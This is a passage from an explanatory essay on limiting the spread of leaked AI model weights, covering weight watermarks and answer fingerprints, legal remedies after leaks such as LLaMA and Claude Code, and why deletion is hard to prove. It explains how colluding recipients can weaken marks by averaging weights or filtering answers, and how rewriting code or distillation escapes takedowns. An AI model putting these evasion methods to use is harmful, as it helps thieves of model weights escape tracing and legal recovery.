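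Recipients can also work together to weaken the marks by averaging the weights of their copies. Averaging two copies halves the strength of each mark, and averaging ten leaves a tenth. A match of 10 would then fall to 1, which is no evidence. The developer can compensate by marking more weights. Marking a hundred million, about 0.14% of a 70-billion-weight model, would give a match of 100, which would still be 10 after averaging ten copies. But comparing copies also reveals which weights differ, so it would be safer to spread each mark over the whole model.

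Secret questions can survive some comparisons too. Suppose each customer's copy has a random half of the 24,576 answers, and a group of customers releases an answer only when all of their copies agree. The strange answers that every member of the group has will still get through:

answers left = 24,576 / 2^(number of customers in the group)

Ten customers would leave 24 strange answers. The chance that a particular innocent customer's copy has all 24 is one in 2^24, or about one in 17 million. Fifteen customers would leave fewer than one on average, and the developer would have nothing to trace the copy with.

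The prospect of being traced might deter a company like Mistral's early customer, which has a contract and a reputation to lose. It would do less to deter an anonymous thief, because the mark would lead to the customer the thief stole from, who may only have guarded the file badly. Even when the customer is responsible, the mark doesn't identify which employee took the file. If a government uses a copy only on an isolated network, the developer may never see a file or an answer to test.

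### What the law can recover

A licence is a contract, so it is the easiest legal tool to use against a known customer, but it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Meta could have sued a researcher who broke LLaMA's terms if it had identified them, but someone who downloaded the model from the torrent had never agreed to those terms.

In the United States, trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model fit this description well. A developer can sue both the thief and people who use the file knowing it was stolen. The claim gets much weaker once the weights are on public websites, where many people may have downloaded them without knowing where they came from. Trade secret law also offers little to a developer that published the weights on purpose.

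Companies turn to copyright after a leak because it doesn't depend on secrecy. But US copyright law protects only works with human authors. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, points out that this complicates a copyright claim over Claude Code, since AI reportedly wrote 90% of it. He thinks Anthropic may still have a valid claim, with significant caveats.

A claim to copyright in weights looks weaker, because a training program sets the numbers automatically and no person writes them. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data and designed the training, but a court might find those choices too remote from the result. Meta did claim copyright in LLaMA. According to Vice, one of Meta's takedown requests alleged copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use", which avoided relying on copyright alone. The websites complied, but that doesn't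 settle who owns the weights.

Websites comply because of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which shields a host from liability for its users' infringements if it removes material promptly after a proper notice. The host therefore has little reason to examine the claim closely. If changes to a repository could resolve the complaint, GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives the user about one business day to make them before GitHub disables the repository. This is faster than a lawsuit, but the Claude Code leak had spread widely within hours.

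The DMCA is also an American law, so it doesn't directly apply to a copy on a German site. European law does have its own procedure for reporting illegal material. A copy shared by torrent is even harder to remove, because there is no single host to notify.

Rewriting leaked code can put it beyond the reach of a takedown notice. Soon after the Claude Code leak, a developer used OpenAI's Codex, another AI programming tool, to produce a Python version. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the Python version's creators claim it contains none of Anthropic's files, and Freire found it still online two weeks later. Distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, could have a similar effect for a leaked model. The new model would contain none of the original's weights, so it wouldn't carry a mark hidden in them, and the original's developer would have to argue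 that copying answers is also infringement.

Export rules could make it illegal to send weights abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists export controls, bans on wide distribution and licences for recipients among the government's options. It also records the objection that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for source code. Even a valid export rule would mainly deter people from sending weights abroad. If the authorities found someone who had done so, they could punish that person but couldn't recall the file.

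### Why deletion is hard to prove

A court can order a known holder to delete a model, and many contracts require deletion, but it is hard to check that the holder has done so. Suppose the Pentagon told Anthropic that it had finished removing Claude from its classified networks. It could show an inspector that its drives had been wiped and its servers no longer had the file. But the Pentagon's suppliers handle the model too, so there might be another copy on a contractor's test machine or in a cloud company's backups. Showing that no copy exists would mean inspecting every drive the file could have reached.

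The usual evidence of deletion is a certificate, a signed statement that the holder has erased the file. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A certificate is reliable only if the holder is honest and keeps good records. A company can sign in good faith without knowing that an engineer copied the model to a laptop, though the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to look for copies.

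An outside audit reduces reliance on the holder's word. Auditors can search storage and backups, and compare the model file's size with records of data leaving the network. They still have to assume that the holder has shown them every machine and that nobody switched off or edited the logs. A copy on a hidden drive would defeat the audit, and a 140 GB model fits easily on a portable drive.

If the developer planned for deletion from the start, trusted hardware gives it better records, because its key server can log every machine that received the decryption key. The developer can then have those machines erase the key and destroy its own copy. This makes the remaining encrypted copies of the model useless, including any that nobody knows about. Keys that expire have the same effect without the developer having to contact the machines again. Both methods assume that nobody extracted the key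 or the decrypted weights while the model was running, for example with the TEE.fail attack.

Cryptographers have also proposed proofs that a particular machine has erased its memory. Perito and Tsudik (2010) described one for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The checker fills the device's memory with random data and then tests whether the device still has all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for the old contents.

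A version of this could work on a server. Suppose the server has 10 TB of storage and the developer sends it 10 TB of random data, which takes about 22 hours at one gigabit per second. If the server secretly keeps a 140 GB model, it has to discard 1.4% of the random data. The developer then asks for 500 small blocks chosen at random:

chance of passing = (1 − 0.014)^500 ≈ 0.0009

A cheating server would therefore fail more than 99.9% of the time. But the test works only if the developer knows how much storage the server really has and is sure that no other computer is supplying the answers. It also shows nothing about copies that left the server before the test began.

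No one can prove that they have deleted every copy of ordinary data, because they could have copied it perfectly beforehand. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) uses the fact that quantum information can't be copied this way to design an encrypted message whose recipient can prove that it is gone. The measurement that produces the proof destroys information needed to read the message, so the recipient can't read it even if they get the key later. Protecting a model this way would require quantum storage, which is far more demanding than the storage a model's file needs today. The method also protects only a message that the recipient hasn't yet decrypted, and a customer who has run the model has already decrypted it.
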